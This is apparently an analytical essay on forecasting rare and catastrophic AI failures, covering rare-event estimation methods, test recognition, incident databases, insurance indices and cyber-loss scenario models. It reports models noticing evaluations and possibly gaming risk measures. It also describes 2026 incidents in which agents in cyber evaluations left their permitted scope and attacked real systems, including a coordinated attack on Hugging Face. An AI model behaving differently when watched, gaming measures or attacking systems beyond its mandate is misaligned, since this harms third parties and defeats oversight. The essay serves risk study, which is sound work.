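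The probabilities also depended heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues had another AI model rewrite each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful reply was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. A measurement for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond when other people word the same request differently.

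A sample of many wordings is more informative. Using 30% of 7,725 reworded requests, the researchers accurately predicted the worst case among the rest. But they split the wordings at random, so most requests presumably had versions in both groups. The result is evidence that the method can predict responses to new wordings of familiar requests, but not much evidence that it can do so for new kinds of request.

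The direct estimates used as a check came from 10,000 samples per request, so they can't confirm probabilities far below one in 10,000. For probabilities that low, the estimate depends on the altered model producing the same kinds of harmful replies as the original. If the altered model rarely produces some of them, the estimate will usually be too low. Angell and colleagues also relied on an AI judge, which can make mistakes, and tested only single replies from models that don't reason before answering.

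Their method requires access to a model's internal workings, which outside testers rarely have for the leading systems. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works without this access. It starts with random prompts, keeps those that produce the most extreme replies, creates variations whose replies are at least as extreme, and repeats. Multiplying the shares kept at each stage gives the probability that a random prompt produces a reply as extreme as those kept at the last stage. If each stage keeps the most extreme tenth, four stages reach a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000.

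Eshra and colleagues used this method to estimate how often twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce excessively long replies. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations. But the starting prompts are artificial strings generated from another model's vocabulary, and the results depend on which vocabulary is used. They warn that the probabilities don't estimate how often the behaviour would occur in real use. The method may be more useful for comparing models under identical conditions.

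### Estimating failures that nobody has found

Importance sampling works only if the altered model or altered inputs produce the failure. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies the theory of AI safety, has tried to remove that requirement. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares importance sampling with a method that can give an estimate even if no one has found an input that causes the failure.

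The alternative, activation extrapolation, uses the model's activations, the numbers inside it just before it produces its next word. Wu and Hilton collected activations from random inputs and split each one into two uncorrelated parts. They then combined every first part with every second part. This turns n real samples into n² artificial ones, so about 65,000 samples become more than 4 billion. The estimate is the share of artificial samples that would make the model produce the output in question.

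Suppose an output requires two internal signals that each occur once in 10,000 inputs. In 65,000 samples, each signal would appear six or seven times. If the signals are independent, they would probably never appear together in those samples, but recombining them correctly gives a probability of about one in 100 million. If the same unusual inputs trigger both signals, the true probability could be as high as one in 10,000, and recombining them as if they were independent could badly underestimate it.

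Wu and Hilton tested both approaches on outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They knew the true values because they had run each model on more than 4 billion inputs. Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was generally more accurate than the other approach. But the models were tiny, with one to four layers, and the "failure" was the choice of a particular next word. Defining a harmful plan in terms of a model's activations would be much harder.

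*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that the extrapolation errs mainly by overestimating the probability of rare events, because two quantities can be uncorrelated without being independent. Overestimating a risk is safer than underestimating it, but a large overestimate could still lead a developer to work on the wrong problem. The paper also proposes a better way to score such estimates, since ordinary measures of error barely distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in a billion.

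Wu and Hilton still favour research on extrapolation despite its weaker results, because developers could use it to train a model to reduce the estimated probability of a failure without first finding an example of that failure. Neither study has yet shown that this works for a dangerous behaviour in a large model.

### Training models to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that the forecast by Jones and colleagues becomes accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small test and a large simulated deployment. They use the test to forecast the highest risk scores in the deployment, measure the error and adjust the model to reduce it.

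A model can become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one experiment where a model had to keep a password secret, training only for predictability reduced the squared forecast error from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore added a rule that ignores any adjustment that would improve the forecast by raising a risk score.

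With that rule, the squared error in the password experiment fell by a factor of about 60, so the typical error fell about eightfold. Ordinary safety training reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6. The highest probability of revealing the password fell by about the same amount in both cases.

The advantage was less clear in a second experiment, in which a simulated agent had to reach a goal while avoiding traps. Training for predictability reduced the squared error 14-fold, but training the agent to perform better reduced it 15-fold. Correcting each forecast for its remaining bias raised the reductions to 52-fold and 26-fold, respectively.

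A version that changes the model as little as possible reduced the squared error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2. The original forecasts for those prompts had all been too low.

These results suggest that developers have some control over how well tests predict rare failures. But the researchers trained the models on large sets of inputs that included the rare, dangerous kinds, then tested them on new examples of the same kinds. We therefore can't expect the method to make a failure predictable if it comes from a kind of input that nobody thought to include. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier system. A model might also learn to lower its measured risk without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password after the part of its reply that the measure checks. The researchers looked for this in one version of the password experiment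 and didn't find it.

### Tests that models recognise

All of these estimates assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or real conversations. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts from every group of traditional evaluations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, even 3 million trials without a failure measure only its behaviour in tests.

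Deployment simulation largely avoids this problem for ordinary misbehaviour. It is less helpful for the most serious kinds, because ordinary conversations seldom give a model a chance to do severe damage. Testers usually have to stage such chances, and models often notice that they are being tested. In tests designed to reveal scheming, GPT-5.2 mentioned being evaluated in its written reasoning 27% of the time, compared with 0.018% in real conversations. The rate was 44% in a group of tests that offered it a chance to sabotage a safety evaluation.

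### Long tasks and real harm

Agents are harder to simulate than conversations. A single task can involve hundreds of actions, such as editing files or sending requests over a network, and each result affects what the agent does next. Letting an unreleased model repeat those actions on live systems could cause the harm the test is supposed to forecast.

Williams and colleagues instead had another AI model simulate the systems the agent was using. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. The simulator could be given the original session, a copy of the code, records of past responses and read-only versions of online services. A third model then tried to distinguish simulated sessions from real ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, compared with the 50%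 expected from guessing.

That is good evidence that simulations of ordinary coding sessions can look realistic. But the record of the original session is less useful when the new model acts differently. A serious loss-of-control incident would probably involve an agent doing something its predecessor never did, so the simulation may be least accurate in those cases.

Changes in how people use AI also matter more for agents than for chat. Sheahan and Carroll used public conversations from 2023 and 2024 to forecast the behaviour of recent models. The forecasts were fairly good for ordinary chat, but the errors were about 37 times larger for the types of misbehaviour most relevant to agents. The old conversations contained few long tasks and little tool use.

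The number of test sessions also limits what the tests can predict. If none of the 120,000 sessions had contained some dangerous action, the rule of three would put its rate below one in 40,000 sessions. Ten million similar sessions after release could still include up to 250 such actions. A developer would also need to know how many of those actions would lead to severe harm, which depends on the systems an agent can reach and whether anyone stops it in time.

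## Can the record of AI incidents be extended to a catastrophe?

Records of AI incidents cover conditions that tests before release can't fully reproduce, including real attackers, careless operators and connections to other systems. The records are growing quickly, so a forecaster might hope to extrapolate from them to larger events, as analysts have tried to do with wars and nuclear accidents.

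The two best-known collections gather reports differently. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit called the Responsible AI Collaborative, invites anyone to submit reports of harm or near harm from AI. Each incident gets one number, however many articles cover it, and by mid-November 2026 the numbering had reached 1828. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), scans mainstream news media worldwide every day (OECD, 2026).

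The monitor's total is almost ten times as large, partly because it includes hazards, which are events that could lead to harm. One of its September 2026 entries is a warning about AI from China's minister of state security. The total isn't stable either. The OECD listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards in a copy of the page whose newest entry was from 14 September, but about 17,048 in a copy whose newest entry was from 16 September.

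### Forecasting the count

In January 2026, a group of forecasters projected that the AI Incident Database would record 6 to 11 times as many incidents a year by 2030. They used Poisson regression, a standard method for counts of events. In its basic form, with a change in the trend at 2021, the model is:

expected incidents in a year = exp(a + b × year + c × years since 2021)

The last term is zero before 2021, so the expected count grows by a factor of exp(b) each year up to 2021 and exp(b + c) each year afterwards. The forecasters let the growth rate change in 2021 because recorded incidents began to rise much faster around then. They also gave recent years more weight. A separate model divided the total among types of incident and projected the fastest growth in malicious use, misinformation and failures of system safety.

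Over five years, a 6- to 11-fold rise means growth of 43% to 62% a year, or a doubling every 17 to 23 months.

The forecasters tested their model by training it on earlier years, predicting 2022 to 2024, and comparing the results with a simple forecast that extended the recent average. Their model wasn't more accurate every year, but it did much better in 2024, when incidents surged. This is modest evidence in its favour, because an average of past years always lags behind a rising count and is easy to beat in a year of rapid growth. The forecasters also used the errors from these three years to set the width of their uncertainty range, so the same years can't show whether the range is right. If they chose the 2021 break after seeing the later data, the test was even easier to pass.

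The paper lists other limits. Its model assumes that incidents occur independently and that growth continues indefinitely, and it ignores future changes in policy. One person compiled half of the reports.

A single editor's choice of what to research can change the incident count by nearly as much as random variation does. Under a Poisson distribution, the standard deviation is the square root of the mean, so a year with 400 expected incidents would usually come within about 20 of that number. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes how reports of manipulated election videos in Kosovo prompted a search back through the local press. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 came from Kosovo. Atherton, who edits the roundups, warns against reading such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

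Early figures are compatible with the forecast. The database added 101 incidents from August to October 2025 and 108 in the next three months, according to Atherton. Later growth was faster. Incident numbers rose by 210 between the end of July and mid-November 2026, which is about 80% faster than a year earlier and above the top of the forecast range. But these figures go by the date an incident was entered, and some of the incidents are old, such as a wrongful arrest from 2021 in the mid-2026 batch.

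Other databases are growing too. Martin Eling, an insurance economist at the University of St. Gallen, compared four databases of AI incidents and lawsuits and found annual growth of 29.7% to 62.2%, depending on the database, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*. Over five years, the lowest rate would multiply the count by less than 4 and the highest by more than 11. Eling cautions that the growth reflects reporting habits, wider use of AI and changes in what the databases cover, as well as any change in the underlying risk. He advises against using the figures to estimate losses.

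### What the count leaves out

A recorded incident requires that someone used an AI system, that it caused or nearly caused harm, and that the event reached the database. Hence:

recorded incidents = uses × incidents per use × share recorded

Suppose that over some period AI use grows tenfold, the number of incidents per use halves, and journalists and editors catch twice as large a share of incidents. Actual incidents then rise fivefold and recorded incidents rise tenfold. Recorded incidents would also rise tenfold if use grew as much but reporting and incidents per use stayed the same, so the count alone can't show whether safety improved. Even the direction of the trend depends on what incidents are measured against, since the OECD notes that they have fallen as a share of all AI news.

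The count also gives every incident the same weight. The mid-2026 batch includes a deadly US strike on an Iranian primary school that reportedly involved an AI targeting system, and a system that misread graduates' names at a college ceremony in Arizona. The chat platform Discord's mistaken ban of more than 8,000 users counts as one incident, as does a fraud that cost a man in Indore about $2,000.

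Most entries have little to do with how AI might cause a catastrophe. Atherton's largest groups were scams and impersonation, with 27 of the 148, and political influence, with 25. Eleven involved agents, cybersecurity or operational misuse. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly finds that misinformation dominates recorded incidents, while lawsuits centre on intellectual property. The total could rise eightfold because fake celebrity endorsements became more common, without any change in the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic.

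Forecasters could get around this by combining the count with a distribution of severity, as Clauset and Woodard did for terrorism. Terrorist attacks can be compared by death toll, but AI incidents range from damaged reputations to deaths, with no common scale of harm. Automated labelling might help. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to classify the reports, along with a pilot study comparing eight models with expert reviewers. Consistent labels would make the record more useful, but they couldn't add extreme events to it.

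The absence of a catastrophe from the record is also weak evidence. None of the roughly 1,800 incidents has killed a tenth of the world's population, the higher threshold in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. By the rule of three, we can be 95% confident only that fewer than about one recorded incident in 600 is a catastrophe of that size. With 3,000 incidents a year, that bound would allow up to about five such catastrophes a year. The reasons for believing the true rate is far lower come from outside the incident record.

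### Fewer incidents per use, larger losses

Insurers need to know both how often losses occur and how large they can get. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that, for AI agents, incidents per unit of use appear to be falling while the largest losses appear to be rising.

For the first claim, they built two indices covering 2023 to 2025. The incident index averages four series: entries about generative AI in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, disclosures by OpenAI, and disclosures by Anthropic. The disclosures include banned accounts, content removals and reports of child sexual abuse material. The use index averages the number of ChatGPT and Gemini users, messages sent to ChatGPT, the amount of text that models process, and business spending, which counts twice. Where the data allow, each series starts at 1 in its first year.

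By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.8 and the use index 19.3, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80%. The number of incidents still nearly quadrupled, because use grew much faster than the incident rate fell.

The ratio still falls when any single series is removed. Its 2025 level is then between 11% and 31% of its 2023 level, depending on which series is left out. When Trout and colleagues removed one or two series at a time, the ratio fell in 44 of 45 combinations, and they attribute the exception to missing data.

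None of the series measures harm per occasion of use, and this check can't correct for that. Lawsuits depend on lawyers' interest and legal theories, banned accounts depend on how hard a company looks for abuse, and reasoning models process far more text for the same task. The one comparison within a single company shows a much smaller improvement than the combined index, which fell by an average of 56% a year. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports rose 5.1-fold and ChatGPT messages rose 5.8-fold, so the ratio of actions and reports to messages fell by only 12%. Better detection by OpenAI could hide some real progress, but there is no way to tell how much.

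Trout and colleagues call the data too noisy and the period too short for strong conclusions, so the figure of 80% deserves little weight. The direction is still plausible, particularly for everyday uses, and it fits the improvement in rule-following that Rabanser and colleagues found in simulated customer service.

The argument that losses are rising relies on examples rather than a fitted distribution. In 2022, an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to honour it for one customer. In 2025, a Minnesota solar company sued Google, alleging that it had lost contracts worth tens of millions of dollars because of false claims in Google's AI search results. By 2026, families had filed a growing number of wrongful-death suits against AI companies. Trout and colleagues expect that each suit could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars.

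Three years of selected examples can't establish a trend in the largest loss. Claims in a lawsuit aren't proven losses, and automated systems had killed people well before 2022, including a pedestrian struck by an Uber test car in 2018. The largest loss in a growing sample also tends to grow even if nothing else changes. With a tail exponent of 0.7, typical of cyber losses, 3.8 times as many incidents would make the largest loss nearly seven times as large. The rise may be real, but the evidence for it is that agents now handle money, code and infrastructure, not the pattern of past losses.

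Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did the calculation and has a commercial interest in AI insurance. The other contributors include people from OpenAI, Anthropic, universities, and insurers and brokers such as QBE, Generali and Aon, but only Trout endorses every claim. Both findings suit the firm, because a falling incident rate makes AI look insurable and a growing tail makes insurance look necessary. However, the firm published how it built its indices in enough detail for others to find the weaknesses.

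### Agents that reached real systems

The most relevant incidents of 2026 are those in which AI agents attacked real computer systems without permission. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Redwood Research, which had access to more than a thousand transcripts, found that about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. METR (2026) estimated that about 700 agents joined the attack.

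A forecaster who followed time horizons could have expected agents to become capable of long, complicated attacks around this time. But time horizons don't measure whether agents will attempt an attack outside their assignment, or whether hundreds will do so together. If 1,200 agents had each decided independently, with a 1% chance of joining, about 12 would have joined, and 700 joining would have been practically impossible. The message board linked their decisions, and testing agents one at a time to measure a failure rate can't detect that effect.

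OpenAI had identified precursors in the weeks before the attack, so METR's investigation covered activity from 26 June onwards. OpenAI also described earlier incidents during training, but it did so at a security conference after the attack, so outsiders couldn't have used that account to predict the attack. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free use of the company's models, and OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered.

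Later that month, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in its own tests. Willison (2026) quotes its technical paper, which reports 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two cyber challenges. The agents targeted real people and organisations, but their attempts failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm. After the Hugging Face attack, another incident of this general kind was foreseeable, but not how often it would happen. The rate of 19 in 122 is a poor estimate of the rate elsewhere, because the models had their safety filters turned off and AISI says that its test design and particular configurations contributed to the result.

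Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes another case, in which its engineers built a cybersecurity test and gave the imaginary target company a name that happened to match a real internet domain. In most runs the models stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful they tried to get into the real domain, which they could reach because the test allowed internet access. No trend in AI capability could have predicted the matching name, though a review of the test's safeguards might have found the open connection.

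In October, agents probed Epoch AI's website during tests that Trajectory Labs ran. The firm said the models were publicly available, so limiting access to unreleased systems wouldn't have prevented the incident. By then there had been enough similar incidents to expect another, but not enough to predict its target.

The January forecast correctly predicted that failures of system safety would become more prominent. But it treated them as more of the same kind of event, and the Hugging Face attack would add perhaps one to its count. Anthropic's April risk report came closer to anticipating how the attack would happen, since it warned that models were skilled at getting around restrictions, but it gave no date or probability for an attack like the one in July.

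All four incidents happened during tests, where agents often have instructions to hack something and fewer safeguards than usual. Such behaviour is therefore probably more common in tests than in ordinary use. Testers also keep detailed logs and look for misbehaviour, so similar actions by a company's own agents might be harder to notice.

### How close did each incident come?

None of these incidents was a catastrophe, but some may have come much closer than others. Severe nuclear reactor accidents are also too rare for us to estimate their risk by counting them, so since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Accident Sequence Precursor programme has estimated how likely each serious fault was to damage the reactor core.

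Analysts take what failed as given, then use a model of the plant to calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. Suppose a reactor loses its main cooling pump. If the backup pump fails once in 100 times and operators then fail to restore cooling once in 50, the conditional probability of core damage is 1/100 × 1/50, or one in 5,000. The programme calls an event a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000. In 2002, inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through most of the thickness of the reactor vessel's lid at one spot. No accident had occurred, but the programme put the probability of core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

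Adding up these probabilities gives a rough estimate of how many severe accidents the year's faults would have produced on average. Here is how the same sum might look for AI agents, with invented numbers:

| Near miss | Number in a year | Chance that each leads to severe harm | Expected severe events |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent leaves its permitted scope but gets into nothing | 200 | 1 in 1 million | 0.0002 |
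| An agent gets into one outside system and staff soon stop it | 5 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.005 |
| Hundreds of agents get into a widely used platform | 1 | 1 in 50 | 0.02 |
| Total | 206 | | 0.0252 |

The single platform attack accounts for nearly 80% of the expected harm. If the mildest events became ten times as common, the total number of events would rise almost tenfold, but the expected harm would rise by only 7%. A second platform attack would barely change the number of events but would raise the expected harm by 79%.

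The third column is hard to fill in for AI. Nuclear analysts have diagrams of every safety system and decades of data on how often pumps and valves fail. Nobody has comparable figures for how often an operator notices a rogue agent in time or how far an intrusion into a platform like Hugging Face could spread. Multiplying failure rates is also valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Reactor operators have to report serious faults to the regulator, whereas much of what the public knows about the 2026 incidents comes from organisations that chose to investigate or publish. Still, even rough probabilities would let analysts rank incidents by how close they came to disaster, which they can't do by counting incidents.

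### When minor accidents are a poor guide

An older idea from workplace safety suggests that counting minor incidents could be enough to forecast serious ones. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for the insurer Travelers, proposed in 1931 that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents with no injury. Safety managers later drew this as a pyramid and inferred that fewer minor accidents at the base would mean fewer disasters at the top. If the ratio held for AI, a forecaster could estimate the number of catastrophes by dividing a projected count of minor incidents by a constant.

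The ratio can fail badly when minor and major accidents have different causes. BP's refinery in Texas City had a good record on personal injuries before an explosion killed 15 workers there in 2005. An independent panel led by the former US secretary of state James Baker concluded that BP had mistaken low injury rates for evidence that its industrial processes were safe. Preventing falls and cuts does little to keep a tower from overfilling with flammable liquid, as happened at Texas City. In the nuclear record compiled by Wheatley and colleagues, too, typical accidents became cheaper after 1980 while the worst became more expensive.

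Minor events can predict major ones when the same sequence of failures leads to both. A stuck valve that operators catch in time, for example, is evidence about the accident that would follow if they missed it. The 11 agent and cybersecurity incidents in the mid-2026 batch are therefore more useful for forecasting a loss-of-control catastrophe than the other 137. Many of those 137 are fabricated legal citations, which are a different kind of failure, and eliminating them might not change the danger from agents.

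Even incidents on the right path can mislead if the people behind them differ from those who would cause a catastrophe.

### Attackers who don't appear in the data

Most cybercriminals want money, and bringing down a banking system is a bad way to get it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) includes this assumption in a model of attacks on financial firms whose agents all run on the same AI model. Nagaraj and Lee work in the US Federal Reserve System, but the views are their own.

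An attacker in their model can rob a single firm or strike the shared AI model, which affects every agent that depends on it. The shared model is better defended, and attacking it invites investigation and retaliation. But its value as a target grows with the number of agents. In words, an attacker prefers it once that number passes:

threshold = (extra cost of the attack + expected penalty + value of robbing one firm) / value of disrupting each agent

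Suppose the extra cost is 45, robbing one firm is worth 10, and disrupting each agent is worth 1. A criminal who faces an expected penalty of 10,000 has a threshold of 10,055 agents, while a hostile state that expects no penalty has a threshold of 55. If 1,000 agents share the model, the criminal will rob single firms and the state will attack the model.

If there were thousands of criminals and one such state, nearly all recorded attacks would be small thefts, and a curve fitted to them would describe what criminals choose to do. Another ten years of thefts would make the curve more precise without making it any better at predicting the state's attack. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that the history of cyber incidents is uninformative about a systemic attack "for incentive reasons rather than small-sample ones". Extreme value methods can't solve this, because the thefts and the state's attack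 don't share a mechanism.

The argument is sound but theoretical. Nagaraj and Lee describe their numbers as illustrative, and their result holds only if the value of the shared target grows with the number of agents while the cost of attacking it does not. If companies defended a widely used model more heavily as it gained customers, the threshold would rise too.

The record isn't quite as empty as the conclusion suggests, either. It includes NotPetya, destructive software that spread through company networks around the world in 2017 and that the US and UK governments attributed to the Russian military. Criminal attacks also show forecasters what attackers can do, even if they reveal little about motives. If thieves use AI agents to break into a type of system, others could do the same.

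To forecast catastrophic misuse, a forecaster would have to estimate how many people or states want to cause a catastrophe and how capable they are, instead of projecting the number of scams. Loss-of-control incidents don't depend on an attacker's motives in the same way. Nagaraj and Lee model accidents, such as a faulty update sent to every agent, as random shocks to a shared system. A forecaster could in principle use an incident record to estimate how often such shocks occur, but small faults in one company's agent aren't evidence of how often a fault will hit every agent at once.

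## Can the probability of a catastrophe be calculated from the steps that lead to it?

A catastrophe that has never happened may begin with events that happen often. Criminals break into company networks every day, and AI agents acted outside their permitted scope several times in 2026. A scenario model breaks a path to harm into steps like these, gives each one a frequency, probability or loss, and combines these values into an estimate for the whole path.

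Scenario models are the main way to connect capability trends to severe harm when there is no record of past catastrophes. A forecaster who can't estimate how a longer time horizon changes the chance of a national blackout may still be able to estimate how it changes an attacker's chance of getting into a power company's network.

### Multiplying the steps

Suppose an attack has six steps, all of which have to succeed, and the attacker has a 30% chance at each. If the steps are independent:

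chance that the attack succeeds = 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.07%

If better AI raises the chance of success at each step to 50%, the whole attack succeeds 1.6% of the time. A moderate improvement at every step makes the attack 21 times as likely to succeed. Errors multiply in the same way, so someone who overestimates the chance at every step by a fifth will overestimate the chance for the whole attack by a factor of three.

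AI may not help with every step. The last column below shows what happens if one of the six, such as obtaining a rare material, stays at 1%:

| Chance of success at each other step | All six steps improve | One step stays at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.07% | 0.002% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 0.03% |
| 90% | 53% | 0.6% |
| 100% | 100% | 1% |

If one of an attack's six steps stays at a 1% chance of success, the whole attack has at most a 1% chance, however capable the AI becomes at the other five. A bottleneck like this can make a rising capability trend look harmless for years. But if the other five steps have reached 90% each and a new model raises the bottleneck step from 1% to 50%, the chance of a successful attack rises from about 0.6% to 30%. A forecaster therefore has to know which step is the bottleneck and what could remove it.

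Assuming that the steps are independent can cause an even larger error. Suppose one target in five is poorly defended, and the attacker has a 90% chance of succeeding at each step against these targets but only 15% against the rest. The average chance at each step is still 30%, but the attack now succeeds 10.6% of the time, which is nearly 150 times the figure for independent steps. Almost all the successes are against the poorly defended targets.

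Forecasters can avoid this error by estimating the chance that each step succeeds, given that the earlier steps did. In this example, that chance rises from 30% at the first step to 60% at the second and about 83% at the third, because the remaining attacks are increasingly those against weak targets. These numbers are easy to calculate here, but for a real attack forecasters would have to use their judgment.

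### From benchmark scores to cyber losses

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied this approach to nine kinds of cyberattack. They did the work for SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management. For each kind of attack:

expected annual loss = actors × attempts per actor × probability that all steps succeed × damage per success

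The first of the method's six stages is to choose the scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and technique. The nine scenarios range from amateurs who divert invoice payments to a state that steals missile designs. SaferAI favoured attacks that had been common in the past and dropped any that seemed unrealistic or unlikely to be helped by AI. This made data easier to find but excluded most of the unprecedented attacks that would matter for a catastrophe.

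In the second stage, the researchers broke each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 things that attackers try to achieve, such as gaining access, spreading through a network and stealing data. An attack succeeds only if every step in its scenario succeeds. If an attacker can try two independent methods, A and B, at the same step, then:

chance that at least one works = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

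The third stage estimates the losses without any help from AI. In one scenario, ten criminal groups of about ten people each attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. They break in through a web application, copy the company's files, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom. SaferAI estimated that each group makes 200 attempts a year, that 6.4% of them succeed, and that each success costs the victim about $0.8 million:

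10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = about $102 million a year

As a check, the researchers calculated that if every ransomware criminal earned as much as the model implies, total ransom payments would be about $600 million a year. A published estimate for 2024 was $813 million. This suggests that the overall scale is reasonable, but the individual factors could still be wrong if their errors cancel out. For example, twenty groups making 100 attempts each would give the same total.

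The fourth stage is to select indicators of AI capability. SaferAI used two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities. SaferAI ranked the tasks on each benchmark by difficulty and measured an AI system's capability by the hardest task the system could complete.

In the fifth stage, experts estimate how each level of capability would change each factor. SaferAI ran a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss them and then revise them. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts it approached took part. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. The ransomware model has ten factors, and SaferAI used five tasks from each benchmark, so each expert had to make 50 estimates per round.

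Because this takes weeks or months, SaferAI used human experts for only that one scenario. For the others, it had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cybersecurity experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

The sixth stage combines the estimates. Each scenario is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which uncertain quantities depend on which others. The benchmark scores influence the number of attackers, the chance of success at each step and the damage, and these determine the total loss. A Monte Carlo simulation picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert gave, multiplies the values and repeats the process many times. Drawing every value from the same expert preserves any tendency that expert has to be optimistic or pessimistic about all the factors.

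The network accounts for one shared cause, the AI's capability. SaferAI also asked experts how likely each step was to succeed if the previous one had. Multiplying these chances gives the right probability if the experts assume that all the earlier steps succeeded too. If they considered only the previous step, their estimates would give the attack on mixed targets in the earlier example a probability of 2.3% instead of 10.6%.

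### What the nine models found

The best AI systems of October 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase was largest for phishing by amateurs, because AI can write personalised messages and research their recipients. Losses were significantly higher still with a hypothetical AI that could reliably complete every task on both benchmarks. The results don't suggest that AI consistently helps either weak or strong attackers more, and no single factor explains most of the increase across the scenarios.

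Expected losses fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers. But they also tended to replace the baseline's lopsided ranges with narrower, more symmetrical ones, which lowers the average even if the most likely value stays the same. At least part of the fall is therefore an artefact of the simulation.

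The simulated experts' estimates for the ransomware attacks on smaller companies show how uncertain the factors are. The table gives the most likely value of each, with the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile in brackets:

| Factor | Without AI | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that completes every benchmark task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Chance of spreading through the network | 65% | 70% (45% to 86%) | 71% (46% to 89%) |
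| Chance of encrypting the data | 80% | 82% (69% to 93%) | 84% (69% to 95%) |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 | $703,000 ($279,000 to $1.8 million) | $761,000 ($381,000 to $1.5 million) |

The changes from left to right are small compared with the ranges. The range for the number of groups alone spans a factor of about 15.

The nine human experts expected AI to increase losses much more than the simulated experts did, in some cases over ten times as much. Their probability estimates were fairly close, differing by less than 6% on average. But for quantities such as the number of groups or the damage per attack, the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. If the number of groups, the attempts per group and the damage were each 70% lower, the expected loss would be 37 times lower. SaferAI therefore warns that its results for the other eight scenarios may be too low. The human experts could instead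 be too pessimistic, and there is no measured outcome to check either set of estimates against.

The human experts also disagreed with one another, mainly about quantities, and more so for harder benchmark tasks. Their average estimate of the total loss was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated outcomes because a minority of very high values pulled it up. One expert gave a value that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently without considering the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every task on a benchmark, regardless of difficulty.

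Some of this disagreement may come from the benchmarks. A reply to the LessWrong post *Quantitative AI risk assessment* calls the reliance on two benchmarks "probably the main limitation" of the approach. The reply says experts have complained that a benchmark task had little to do with the attack step they were estimating. For example, SaferAI's model links negotiating a ransom to a hacking puzzle, though the two have no obvious connection.

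Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. They consider the results illustrative, though possibly useful for comparing risks and setting priorities. Comparisons between scenarios still need care, because the simulated experts' narrow ranges lowered some results more than others. The models are more useful for locating disagreements, because two people who disagree about a total can check whether they differ over the number of attackers, the chance of getting in or the cost of a successful attack.

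### Expected losses and catastrophic losses

These models calculate an average annual loss, which isn't enough to forecast a catastrophe. The $102 million in the ransomware example comes from 128 successful attacks costing about $0.8 million each. A $102 billion disaster every 1,000 years would produce the same average annual loss. But the probability of losing more than $100 billion in a given year would be about 0.1% with the rare disaster and practically zero with the ransomware attacks.

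The Monte Carlo ranges describe uncertainty about the average year, not how bad a single year could be, so they don't provide this probability. The curves that SaferAI fits to the damage estimates also have a maximum value, so they can't represent a heavy tail. Murray and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest modelling the tail separately. In their largest infrastructure scenario, about a million customers lose power and losses reach billions of dollars, far below the Forecasting Research Institute's threshold of $100 billion.

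The models also assume that attackers have full access to an AI system's dangerous capabilities and that defenders don't respond with better defences of their own. Both assumptions raise the estimates. Entirely new kinds of attack are harder to include because the models multiply a baseline by the increase due to AI. If nobody currently attempts an attack, its baseline is zero, so the estimate is zero too.

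### Separating the storytellers from the underwriters

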